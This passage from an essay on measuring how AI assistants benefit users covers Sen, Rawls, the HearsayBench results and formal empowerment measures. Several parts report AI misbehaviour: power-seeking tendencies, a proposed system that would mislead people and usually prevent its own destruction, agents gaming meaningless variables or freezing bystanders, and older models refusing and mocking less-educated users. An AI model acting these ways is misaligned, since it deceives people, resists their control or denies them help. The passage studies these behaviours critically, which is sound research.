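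An assistant guided by predicted satisfaction would look for data on people like her. Suppose Ruth rates her present life at 7 out of 10, and a survey of nuns finds an average of 8. The assistant would tell her to go. But the survey missed everyone who had left. If 4 entrants in 10 leave and rate their lives at 5, while the 6 who stay rate theirs at 8, the average for all entrants is

(4 × 5 + 6 × 8) ÷ 10 = 6.8

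and the same assistant would tell her to stay at the hospital. Better data would fix this error and leave another. The order trains its members to be content with little, so some of the high scores come from a change in what the nuns want, and Ruth would have to decide whether she wants to be changed in that way. She may also reply that she is not entering a convent to be happier.

An assistant guided by Ruth's own values would begin with her reasons. If she wants to give up her money to be free for prayer, it would help her compare orders, write her application and choose who should receive her savings. If it learned that she mainly wanted to escape an understaffed ward, it might mention a long retreat or a different job. This approach comes closest to what a good friend would do, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. Ruth may be writing after a week of night shifts, and an assistant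 that restated her words more eloquently could make exhaustion sound like a calling. The assistant should direct her to her tradition's ways of testing a calling, including the years before final vows and the advice of older nuns who have watched other newcomers stay or leave.

Under the two-level proposal, Ruth has given the assistant a thick aim, so it should work towards that aim. It should still tell her once, clearly, about her pension, her nursing registration and her right to leave. If she answers that keeping 20,000 in reserve would make her vow a pretence, it should help her give the money away.

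## Evidence on who can turn AI help into benefit

Under the two-level proposal, Ruth and everyone else would start with the same default help. A developer who measured benefit purely by resources would count two people with the same assistant as equally well served, but Sen would expect them to benefit differently because people's conversion factors differ. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, give the example of a bicycle, which is far more useful to someone in the Netherlands than to someone in a desert. Studies of AI assistants mostly support Sen, although the people who gain most are not always those who were already better off.

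### Advice that people cannot follow

A Filipina worker in Riyadh asks an AI assistant whom she can call on a Sunday. Her employer has her passport, and she urgently needs to leave. She doesn't explain the sponsorship system that ties her visa to her employer, because everyone around her knows about it. Advice to resign and fly home would suit a worker who had her passport and could quit freely, but it doesn't fit her situation.

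Her message is one of 400 that Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues wrote for *HearsayBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can advise people who lack the obvious options. They invented the people but took their circumstances from reports by United Nations agencies and Human Rights Watch, covering more than 80 regions. Each message hints at a constraint without stating it. In one, a girl watches her twin brother leave for school each morning, and the model has to infer that she lives in Afghanistan, which bars girls over twelve from secondary school. The researchers tried having models write the messages, but these tended to state the constraint outright or hide it so well that nobody could find it.

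They sorted the constraints into Sen's three kinds of conversion factor, and left two messages unlabelled:

- Social (341 messages): laws, customs, and people with power over the writer, such as traffickers or corrupt officials.
- Environmental (45): distance, missing roads and clinics, or a collapsed economy.
- Personal (12): illness, disability, or difficulty with reading and paperwork.

To check that the messages were realistic, the researchers showed 200 of them, chosen at random, to 57 people from 37 countries, each of whom saw only messages from their own region. These readers first guessed who was writing and what limited that person, then learned the intended background and judged whether such a person would write that way. They correctly guessed the situation in 189 cases, or 94.5 per cent. The researchers found most of the readers through university networks for international students,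 so the readers knew the regions, but probably few had been bonded labourers or stateless.

Another AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on understanding of the person's situation, whether the person could follow the advice, appropriate tone, and honesty about uncertainty. For these scores, the judge first had to quote the words in the message that revealed each constraint, so that no model was penalized for missing something it could not have inferred. Two further scores, for physical and social safety, used the full hidden background, because advice can endanger someone even when the danger was impossible to guess. The table shows results for six of the 15 models, with the two safety scores averaged.

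| Model | Understanding | Feasibility | Drop between them | Tone | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 5% | 4.76 | 3.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 13% | 4.34 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.18 | 3.63 | 13% | 4.21 | 2.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.03 | 3.11 | 23% | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 26% | 3.71 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.38 | 1.57 | 34% | 2.13 | 1.95 |

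All 15 models scored lower on feasibility than on understanding, by 24 per cent on average, and none averaged above 3.1 on safety. Many answers assumed that police, courts and families would take the user's side. Some models told a Pakistani child in debt bondage at a brick kiln to communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness. Two models correctly pointed the worker in Riyadh to the Philippine embassy but gave her phone numbers that the embassy does not publish. Six models referred a woman in Bangladesh to the same legal aid organisation, each with a different wrong number.

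Averaged over all the models, feasibility was 2.99 where the constraint came from law or public policy, 2.56 where it came from social norms, and 2.25 where somebody had power over the writer. A likely reason is that laws are written down, whereas facts such as which local officer works with traffickers rarely are. Safety differed little between the social, environmental and personal messages (2.64, 2.51 and 2.45). There were only 12 personal messages, which is too few to say much about disability or literacy.

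The stronger models also had the widest gap between how caring their answers sounded and how safe they were. Iranmanesh and colleagues call this gap "paper empathy" and report that it correlates at 0.96 with a model's overall score. Some of that correlation is automatic, because tone counts towards the overall score and safety does not. Users may still assume an answer is safe because it sounds caring.

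These results have some weaknesses. Nobody acted on the advice, and each model had only one message to go on. The main judge and GPT-5.5, which the researchers used to check the judge's scores, were both among the 15 models tested. But the main judge agreed well with human annotators from the regions concerned (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The 24 per cent figure compares scores on two different scales, and a 4 for understanding may not be worth the same as a 4 for feasibility. The low safety scores partly reflect dangers that the models could not have known about. Every writer in the test faces a severe constraint, so the test cannot show how much less they get from an assistant than other people do.

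### The same request in better and worse English

Measuring that difference requires giving a model the same request from different people. For *Lost in Translation* (2026), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens took real requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate each into several English versions of varying fluency. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 models with downloadable weights. Spelling and grammar mistakes in a request rarely reappeared in the answer, but poorly organised requests with a narrow vocabulary tended to get answers with the same faults.

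Less fluent requests also got worse answers overall. The researchers rated several aspects of fluency, such as spelling and how fully the writer developed their ideas, on a four-point scale. Each additional point on one aspect was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. If the relationship is linear, moving from the bottom to the top of the scale on the most important aspect would add 0.42 points (3 × 0.14), while making a model ten times larger added only about 0.21. The people in this study were simulated too, and the model that judged the answers agreed only moderately with human raters. The study scored only the first answer, so a real user might have caught up by asking again, though that would take extra time.

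A Chinese speaker could avoid the problem by writing in Chinese, but she might get worse answers that way too. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared models on questions that do not depend on local culture. Every model did better in English than in any of the 13 other languages tested, including Chinese and French. The two studies use different scales, so we can't tell from them whether poor English or good Chinese would serve her better.

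Older models also responded differently depending on what they were told about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added short user biographies to multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate on a test of common misconceptions when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker. Claude refused to answer almost 11 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography, and sometimes mocked the way they spoke. These models are now obsolete, and the researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures. But current assistants remember far more about their users, so developers have good reason to repeat the test.

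In these studies, part of the disadvantage of having poor English comes from how companies build the models, so it is not purely a personal conversion factor. Pogge would compare this to a town that directs traffic with signals its blind residents cannot perceive. A resourcist can say that a Swahili speaker who gets worse answers has received a worse product, and so has fewer resources than an English speaker with the same subscription. This reply works when the answers differ in quality, but not when two people get equally good answers and only one can use them.

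Skill in asking falls somewhere in between. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic found a correlation above 0.92 between the years of schooling needed to understand a user's request and those needed to understand Claude's reply. That does not show that educated people benefit more, since a simple answer to a simple question may be what someone needs. Anthropic (2026) reported in its March Economic Index that people who have used Claude for longer are more likely to get a successful response. They may have learned to ask better questions, or the people who got poor results may have given up early.

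### Experiments with people

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina in the autumn of 2025. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. They had to read several sources, diagnose the problem and write a reply proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The researchers compared the scores of people who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course with the scores of people who had less education. They measured scores in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary.

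Without AI, the more educated participants were 0.55 standard deviations ahead. The assistant raised their scores by 0.83 and those of the less educated by 1.24, which left a gap of

0.55 − (1.24 − 0.83) = 0.14

The assistant closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people. Lack of education usually limits what people can do with a resource, but it mattered much less once the assistant could do the reasoning and writing. The remaining gap is consistent with the chat logs, in which more educated people gave more detailed instructions and organised the work somewhat better.

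Participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Among the less educated participants, those who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they had kept some of the benefit, but they still scored 0.20 below the more educated participants who had used it. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task even if they put in little effort themselves, but only those who also kept working at the problem did much better on the later questions. Whether AI makes the two groups nearly equal therefore depends partly on whether they will always have it.

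At the Chinese shopping company Alibaba, an AI assistant helped less skilled customer-service agents most and made the best agents' results worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment, apparently from around the start of 2024, in which a random group of agents got an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. On average, these agents became faster and customers rated them higher, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Agents with low ratings before the experiment improved the most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back. These top agents also spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly, apparently because the assistant disrupted their routine for handling several chats at once.

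Both experiments suggest that AI helps weaker performers most, but other research is mixed. Cruces and colleagues cite an earlier study of 5,172 support agents by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which novices and less skilled agents gained over 30 per cent and the most experienced gained little. But they also cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers by Daniotti and colleagues, in which the productivity gains went mainly to experienced developers.

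*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in Kenya with 640 owners of small businesses, such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafes. A random half could put questions on WhatsApp to an AI business adviser that used GPT-4, a model now several generations old, and the rest got a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. The estimated effect was a gain of about 15 per cent for owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median, and a loss of nearly 10 per cent for the others. The evidence for the loss is fairly strong, but the evidence for the gain is weaker because its 95 per cent confidence interval just includes zero.

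Suppose one owner earns 40,000 shillings a month and another earns 10,000. With the adviser, they would earn 46,000 and 9,000, and the gap between their incomes would grow from 30,000 to 37,000. A measure that counted only access to the adviser would show the same benefit for both.

Otis and colleagues first thought the weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The version published in Management Science, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, drops this explanation. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as lowering prices or buying advertisements, while stronger owners picked ideas that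 suited their business. One car-wash owner, for example, began selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

If this is right, judgement was the conversion factor that mattered. But the researchers divided owners by how well their businesses were doing, which also depends on location, savings and competition. An owner with good judgement still can't sell soda to waiting customers if she has none. Some owners may therefore have failed to benefit from the adviser for environmental reasons. The researchers also revised their explanation, which is another reason for caution.

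These results may differ because the assistant left more to the user in some experiments than in others. In Argentina, participants had all the relevant facts, and the assistant could write most of the answer. At Alibaba, the company's procedures largely determined what a good solution was. In Kenya, each owner had to decide which suggestions suited her own shop, and she bore the loss if she chose badly. The people in HearsayBench are closer to the Kenyan owners, because the most important fact about their lives is missing from the message. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the experiments also differed in models, participants and length.

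The benefit of AI health advice also depends on the user. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 per cent of American adults said they had asked an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. It also cites a test of ChatGPT Health that used written cases rather than real patients. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have treated at home. Even at the same error rate, people who know less about medicine could be harmed more, because they are less able to recognise a bad answer. Someone who doesn't know the signs of a stroke, for example, may wait until morning instead of calling an ambulance.

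### Better assistants instead of a new metric?

A resourcist can accept all of this and still say that developers need to improve the assistant and teach people to use it, not change how they measure benefit. HearsayBench itself provides the strongest evidence for this. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, feasibility rose from 2.75 to 4.17, and the drop from understanding to feasibility shrank from 26 to 5 per cent. The users' circumstances were the same, so the better product explains the whole improvement. But social safety, meaning protection from punishment by family, employers or community, rose much less, from 2.45 to 2.68, while physical safety rose from 2.73 to 3.48.

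Redesigning an assistant can help people even without a stronger model. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an assistant that guided people step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. The study, offered to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App, found that people who used the step-by-step versions more often felt prepared and knew what they wanted to ask. They answered a survey right after the conversation, so the results do not show whether their appointments went better.

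There is less evidence on training. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, ran a trial with 592 Australians who had no university education. People who watched a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions were less inclined to use it for risky ones (an average rating of 2.42 out of 5) than people who saw a set of images (2.69). The trial measured what people intended to do. A lesson like this might prevent harm, but mainly by persuading people to use AI less, which does not help them benefit from it as much as others do.

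*Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes a field experiment with 515 startups. Firms that learned how others had reorganised their work around AI found 44 per cent more uses for it. But these firms were already growing fast, more like the stronger half of the Kenyan sample than the weaker half.

Improvements like these can help everyone without closing a gap. Suppose 80% of people who read well get the right medical care after asking an assistant, but only 50% of people who read poorly do. A redesign that raises the figures to 90% and 60% helps both groups equally and leaves the 30-point gap unchanged. If it raises them to 90% and 85%, the gap shrinks to 5 points and the resourcist's remedy has worked. Average results improve in both cases and access stays the same, so a developer who tracked only those measures could not tell whether the gap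 had narrowed.

To learn which has happened, someone has to find out what people with different conversion factors manage to do with the assistant. Pogge can accept this, because he allows capability theorists' lists to be used to check whether a resourcist standard works. He could also point out that the Kenyan losses show up in income, a resource that Rawls already counts. So the experiment discredits access to AI as a measure of benefit without discrediting primary goods. The worker in Riyadh is a harder case for him. Whether she can get out depends on whether the advice is good, but her wages may be the same either way, and she has a formal right to contact her embassy in both cases.

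### What finding would decide between them

Researchers could test the two views by comparing people whose resources match. Everyone in the trial would have a similar income and get the same training and the same assistant, with equally good answers in their own language. The researchers would record who completed a task that matters in most people's lives, such as getting a benefit they were entitled to or seeing a doctor in time. If literacy, disability and legal status no longer predicted who succeeded, a good measure of resources would miss little, and resourcists would be right to rely on it in practice. If those conditions still predicted success, the measure would be missing something that affects what people can do.

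A second stage could test the remedy. Suppose an extra hour of human help for every user left the gap unchanged, but three extra hours for struggling users closed it. To distribute help well, a developer would then need to know what people can and cannot do. That result would favour Sen's approach as a guide to distributing help, even if the help itself consisted of ordinary resources. If the extra hour for everyone closed the gap, the developer could provide it without assessing anyone.

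The evidence slightly supports Sen, because the Kenyan owners had the same adviser and similar answers but got different results. However, their savings and locations also differed, and his argument needs a comparison between people with equal resources. There is also very little evidence on disability, where Sen's objection began. The experiments in Argentina, in Kenya and at Alibaba grouped people by education or past performance, and only nine of the 400 messages in HearsayBench concern a physical or mental condition. A trial with blind users, wheelchair users and people with learning disabilities would test his claim much more directly. Even if it found a clear gap in benefit, that would not settle whether justice requires anyone to close it.

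## Formal measures of human options for AI systems

A trial like that would need a way to score what each person can do with an assistant's help. Several groups of AI researchers have proposed formulas for this. The formulas depend on how many different outcomes a person could bring about, so an AI system could compute them from a model of the world without being told which outcomes are good. If one of them worked, a developer could automatically apply a thin standard to every user and train an assistant to raise users' scores.

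### Control measured in bits

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of control that applies to any agent, animal or machine. They wanted to spare designers from writing and adjusting a new objective for every case. An agent's *empowerment* is the most information that its actions can carry about the state of the world some steps later:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

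Here A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the later state. The mutual information I(A; S′) is how much someone could learn about the action by seeing the state. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions.

*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, describes empowerment as how much an agent can reliably and perceptibly influence the world. Suppose a woman stands in a hallway with four doors to four rooms. If she can open all of them, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because anyone who later finds her in a room knows which of the four doors she chose. If all four doors lead to the same room, her empowerment is 0 because her choice makes no difference. If the hallway is so dark that she reaches the room she wants only half the time, and otherwise ends up in one of the other three at random, her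 empowerment is about 0.21 bits.

A key or more money usually increases a person's empowerment, whatever her goals are, so empowerment resembles Rawls's primary goods. But Rawls would count the key itself, whereas empowerment depends on which doors she can get through. In that respect, empowerment is closer to a capability.

Alexander Turner and colleagues defined an agent's *power* as how well it could do from its current position, averaged over a wide range of possible goals. Suppose we do not know what the woman wants, so we give each room a random value between 0 and 1. With one open door, she gets 0.5 on average. With four, she can choose the best room, which is worth 0.8 on average. This measure is closer to Rawls's reasoning, because a person behind the veil of ignorance does not know her own aims and so has the same reason to want open doors. Turner and colleagues were concerned,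 though, that a capable AI system might seek power for itself. They proved that, under certain symmetry conditions, agents that pursue their goals optimally tend to prefer positions with many options.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a world with a finite number of states, empowerment guarantees some success at unknown goals. The proof considers an agent that learns what it wants only after reaching a position, then picks the best course of action available. On the scale the paper uses, the agent's average gain is at least about half its empowerment.

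The guarantee holds only if the unknown goals are equally likely to favour any state of the world. If people care about some states more than others, a position can have high empowerment and be of almost no use to them. The guarantee also fails where outcomes vary continuously. A thermostat with a thousand settings between 20 and 20.01 degrees gives its owner about ten bits of control, but no setting makes anyone noticeably warmer. Even with finitely many outcomes, the position with more empowerment may have lower average success. Human aims, though varied, are not spread evenly over everything that could happen, so an assistant that raised people's empowerment could miss most of what they care about.

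### From one person's goals to everyone's power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) argues that a measure of power should refer directly to goals. Drawing on Sen's capability approach, it suggests that AI systems should try to increase people's power and spread it fairly instead of guessing what each person wants. Its measure of power has three layers.

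The first is *goal attainment*, C. A goal is any set of states of the world that a person might count as success. C is the probability that she would reach the goal if she tried, with a discount for delay. It is 1 once she has reached the goal and 0 if she has no chance. The second layer combines these numbers into her individual power:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …)

The sum covers every goal she might have, whether or not she has it now. The third layer combines the power of persons 1, 2 and so on:

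P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

Heitzig and Potham derive these shapes from axioms. They require *neutrality* for individual power, which means that it depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on what they are. Unattainable goals must add nothing. Shifting some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, because people can plan around reliable options, and this requires ζ to be above 1. If a person's life divides into two unrelated areas, her power must be the sum of her power in each, which requires the logarithm. The total, P, must count everyone alike, rise when power is transferred from a stronger person to a weaker one, and stay the same when an all-powerful person is added.

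This example uses ζ = 2 and ξ = 1 and ignores delay, which is strictly a limiting case because the discount never quite disappears. Ann can reach 4 goals with certainty. Ben can try for the same 4 but reaches each with probability 0.5.

- Ann's power is log₂ (4 × 1²) = 2 bits.
- Ben's power is log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits.
- Together, P = −log₂ (2^(−2) + 2^0) = −log₂ 1.25 ≈ −0.32.

Suppose an assistant could either double the number of goals Ann can reach or raise Ben's chances to 0.75. Doubling Ann's goals to 8 gives her 3 bits and raises P to −0.17. Improving Ben's chances gives him log₂ (4 × 0.75²) ≈ 1.17 bits and raises P to 0.53, so the assistant should help Ben. Adding goals for Ann alone could not raise P above 0, no matter how many were added.

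Ben's score of 0 is open to question, because someone who faces a single certain outcome and has no choice also scores 0, and many people would rather be Ben. If ζ were 1, he would have 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry. If one of *k* outcomes will happen at random whatever a person does, ζ = 2 gives her −log₂ *k* bits, the negative of the log₂ *k* bits she would have if she were in full control. This symmetry is elegant, but it is not evidence of how much people value reliability compared with variety. Somebody still has to choose ζ, much as Rawls's legislators have to choose the weights in his index.

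The choice of ξ matters even more for a system with many users. As ξ grows, the result depends more and more on the weakest person's power, approaching Rawls's difference principle. With ξ = 1, the protection is much weaker. If three people have 1 bit each, large enough gains to two of them can outweigh the third person's loss of that bit. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains to *k* other people can make up for such a loss if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. A developer would therefore need a ξ of about 20 to protect one person in this way against the gains of a million others.

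P also falls when the population grows. For example, P is 2 for Ann alone but 1 for Ann and an equally powerful neighbour. A company that gained users during the year could not tell from P whether it had served people better. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their measure is likely to raise problems of population ethics when it covers very large groups.

### How differences between people get in

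C is the probability that a particular person would reach a goal given how she would really behave, not how a perfect planner would. The AI system therefore needs a model of how people would act given each goal they might have. In the model Heitzig and Potham sketch, a person sometimes acts from habit and otherwise tends to choose better actions over worse ones, but doesn't always find the best. She also has beliefs, perhaps false, about what other people will do.

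This allows the measure to include the conversion factors from London and Heidari's model. These factors can remove actions (as the bus steps do for Omar), change an action's outcome, or make a person less likely to choose the right action. Suppose two people use the same assistant to apply for any of four benefits. One reads well and would succeed at each application with probability 0.8, while the other would succeed with probability 0.4. Their scores are log₂ (4 × 0.8²) ≈ 1.36 bits and log₂ (4 × 0.4²) ≈ −0.64 bits.

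The behaviour model also changes what counts as help. An assistant that maximised empowerment in the 2005 sense would offer as many choices as it could. Heitzig and Potham show that theirs would stop adding choices when people started to make too many mistakes. On their model, someone who picks the right item from a menu of two about 88 per cent of the time has the most power with a menu of about six. With fifty items, the same person would score below 0, which is worse than having no choice.

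The measure also handles adapted preferences well. It depends on what a girl could achieve if she wanted to go to school, so her score does not rise if she stops wanting to. But someone has to predict how she would pursue a goal she does not have, and there may be little evidence for that prediction. If the model wrongly assumes that she could walk into the local school and enrol, her score will hide her disadvantage. Heitzig and Potham warn that a system might come to rely on convenient but inaccurate models of this kind, and they call for independent tests of the whole approach.

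Some of the assumptions about people are not meant to be accurate. In an earlier version of *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) have the system assume that people expect the worst from it unless it has committed to something better. They chose this assumption to give the system a reason to make clear commitments. That may be good engineering, but a score that depends on such an assumption is not simply an estimate of what people can do.

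A measure of options also doesn't remove every motive for influencing people. Heitzig and Potham expect that their system might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs would help them cooperate and so reach more of their goals. They also expect it to let people pause it in many circumstances but usually to stop them from destroying it, because people would then lose its help permanently. To reduce people's dependence on the system, they suggest making it assume that it may break down at any time. It would then have a reason to ensure that someone like Frank could still write his own letters.

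### One goal or five?

Suppose Ann's four goals are to visit her sister, sing in a choir, go swimming and eat out. Someone replaces "eat out" with the five restaurants in her town, all of which she could already go to. She now has 8 attainable goals instead of 4, so her power rises from 2 bits to 3, although nothing in her life has changed. P rises from −0.32 to −0.17, as it did when she really gained four new goals.

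The change can also alter who counts as worse off. Suppose one user can do everything on the original list except eat out, because every restaurant has steps, and another can do everything except sing in a choir. Each can reach three goals and has 1.58 bits. On the revised list, the first user still has 1.58 bits, but the second can reach seven goals and has 2.81 bits. If the designers had instead listed twenty choirs and one restaurant, the second user would count as worse off.

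The neutrality axiom treats all goals on a list equally, but the choice of goals can still favour some parts of life over others. A designer who knows a lot about food and little about religion might list forty cuisines and only one item for worship. An assistant that maximised the resulting score would do more to protect people's access to restaurants than to churches, even though nobody had judged that food matters more than worship.

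Heitzig and Potham recognise that a badly drawn list of goals could distort the measure, since some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal instead of writing a separate list. Whoever builds the world model then chooses what counts as a goal. If the model records which restaurant Ann visits but not which church, the same bias returns. Heitzig and Potham mention the model's level of detail as a possible problem.

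Agents trained to empower themselves behave differently depending on which variables are counted. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball. When they counted control over all 42 variables, including the robot's joints, its position and the ball's position, it walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. When they counted only control over the ball's position, it went to the ball. In a survival game, they counted only control over what the agent was carrying, leaving out health and hunger because full control over health includes the ability to make oneself ill. Without such restrictions, they warn, an agent may raise its score by manipulating "controllable but meaningless variables".

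These choices were sensible, and the researchers could make them because they knew what they wanted the robot to do. For a person, deciding which variables are meaningless is close to deciding which parts of life matter. A developer can defend some of these decisions without ranking ways of life, such as ignoring a thousandth of a degree on the thermostat, because hardly anyone cares about the difference. The decision about choirs and restaurants is harder to defend this way.

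### When options differ in worth

Economists met the same difficulty before anyone tried to build it into a machine. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to compare the freedom that different sets of options give a person. They proposed three axioms:

1. If each of two sets contains only one option, neither offers more freedom than the other.
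2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that anyone who accepts all three axioms has to rank sets by what they call "the naive principle of simply counting the number of available options". For example, under the first axiom, being able to travel only by train offers as much freedom as being able to travel only in a blue car. If both travellers also get the option of a red car, the third axiom implies that a train and a red car must offer exactly as much freedom as a blue car and a red car, although most people would say that the traveller with the train has more choice.

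Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the same ranking as simple counting when a person can reach all of her available goals with certainty, since I is then the logarithm of the number of goals. It improves on counting by allowing for uncertain success, but it still assumes that every goal is worth the same.

Sen rejected Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom. If we measure freedom by counting options, three jobs that a woman would hate give her as much freedom as three that she would love. Sen held that we cannot judge how much freedom a set of options offers without considering how people value those options, or what reason they have to value them. The philosopher Charles Taylor had made a similar objection in 1979, in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty*. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had very few traffic lights. Londoners had to stop at red lights many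 times a day, whereas a ban on worship would interfere with far fewer acts. If we only counted restrictions, Albania might be the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd, because freedom of religion matters far more than not having to stop at traffic lights.

A defender of counting can reply that important options usually lead to many others. A woman who learns to read can go on to study, follow the news and apply for better jobs, so literacy will add a lot to her score even without extra weight. This reply works well for literacy, health and money, which is why these formulas seem to capture primary goods, but it works badly for religion. Worship may open few further options, and Rawls had other reasons for ranking liberty of conscience above income. A pure count leaves out his view of what citizens need, and without that view there is no way to explain why Taylor's traffic lights matter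 less than the churches.

Weights could solve the problem of the five restaurants. If each restaurant counted as one-fifth of an option, Ann would be back at log₂ (3 + 5 × 1/5) = 2 bits. But someone would have to decide that the restaurants together are worth as much as the choir. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could start with no assumptions about a person's goals and give more weight to some as it learned about her. This seems a good compromise for an assistant helping one user, particularly if she can set the weights herself. It does not help a developer who has to compare her with someone else, because the comparison requires a common set of weights, which brings back the index problem.

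Even with perfect weights, the measure would favour having options over giving them up. Ruth, the nurse who wants to take a vow of poverty, would lose much of her measured power on the day she gave away her savings. An assistant following the formula would not have to stop her, since being able to take the vow is itself one of her options. In a simplified case, Heitzig and Potham show that their system would ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order, and would eventually obey. If people give the wrong command a tenth of the time and mind delay only a little, it asks once. The two-level proposal would have the assistant do nearly the same for Ruth. But their proof assumes that the system's objective counts only her present power. If it also counted the power she would have in ten years, the system would have a reason to keep her waiting.

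### Training assistants to empower people

Heitzig and Potham have studied their objective through proofs and toy models and left large-scale tests to later work. Other researchers have trained assistants with versions of the older information measure, mostly in small simulated worlds.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, asked what happens to other people when an assistant empowers only its user. They generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander were programs that walked towards their own goals. The researchers trained one set of assistants to raise the user's empowerment over the next three steps and another set to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistants left the bystander with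 less empowerment than an assistant that acted at random did.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked a passage or stood on the bystander's goal. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user had nothing to gain from its release. In the last condition, assistants that served the user's inferred goal repeatedly froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference, whereas the empowering assistants expected the bystander to move randomly.

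On this evidence, aiming at a user's options harms others less than aiming at her goal, at least when the assistant is powerful. The two kinds of training differed by a statistically significant amount only in the last two rows. The researchers' definition counts any loss of empowerment, however small, so the percentages measure how often bystanders lost empowerment but not how much they lost.

Heitzig and Potham's P would count the bystander as well as the user. Yang and colleagues tried a simpler version by training assistants to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The researchers gave both characters equal weight and admit that they had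 no objective way to choose the weights. A company that sells assistants to landlords would likewise have to decide how much weight to give tenants.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tested a coding assistant with real people. Computing a programmer's empowerment directly would be very difficult, so they used the predictability of code as a proxy. Writing easily predicted code gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out. They therefore trained the assistant to fill in that code and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. They used a language model to find the longest continuation with a high enough probability, and trained the assistant to suggest only that much. They did not need anyone to rate the suggestions.

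The researchers first tested the assistant on 554 competitive programming problems, with another language model in the programmer's place. The simulated programmer solved almost three times as many problems, on average, as it did with assistants trained in a more usual way. In a double-blind study, 18 people then spent 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained one that made suggestions of limited length. Fourteen said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other's, and later deleted less of the code they had accepted from it. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with about 333 for the other.

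These results are encouraging for an assistant that stops at the right point, but they are much weaker evidence that it gave people more options. Its suggestions were about half as long as the other assistant's, so some participants may have liked being interrupted less. The evaluation also relied partly on which assistant participants preferred. That makes satisfaction part of the test for a measure of options that was supposed to replace it. Predictable code can also be important. Most programmers might handle an error in the same way, but an assistant that filled in the usual code would take the decision away from someone who had a good reason to handle it differently.

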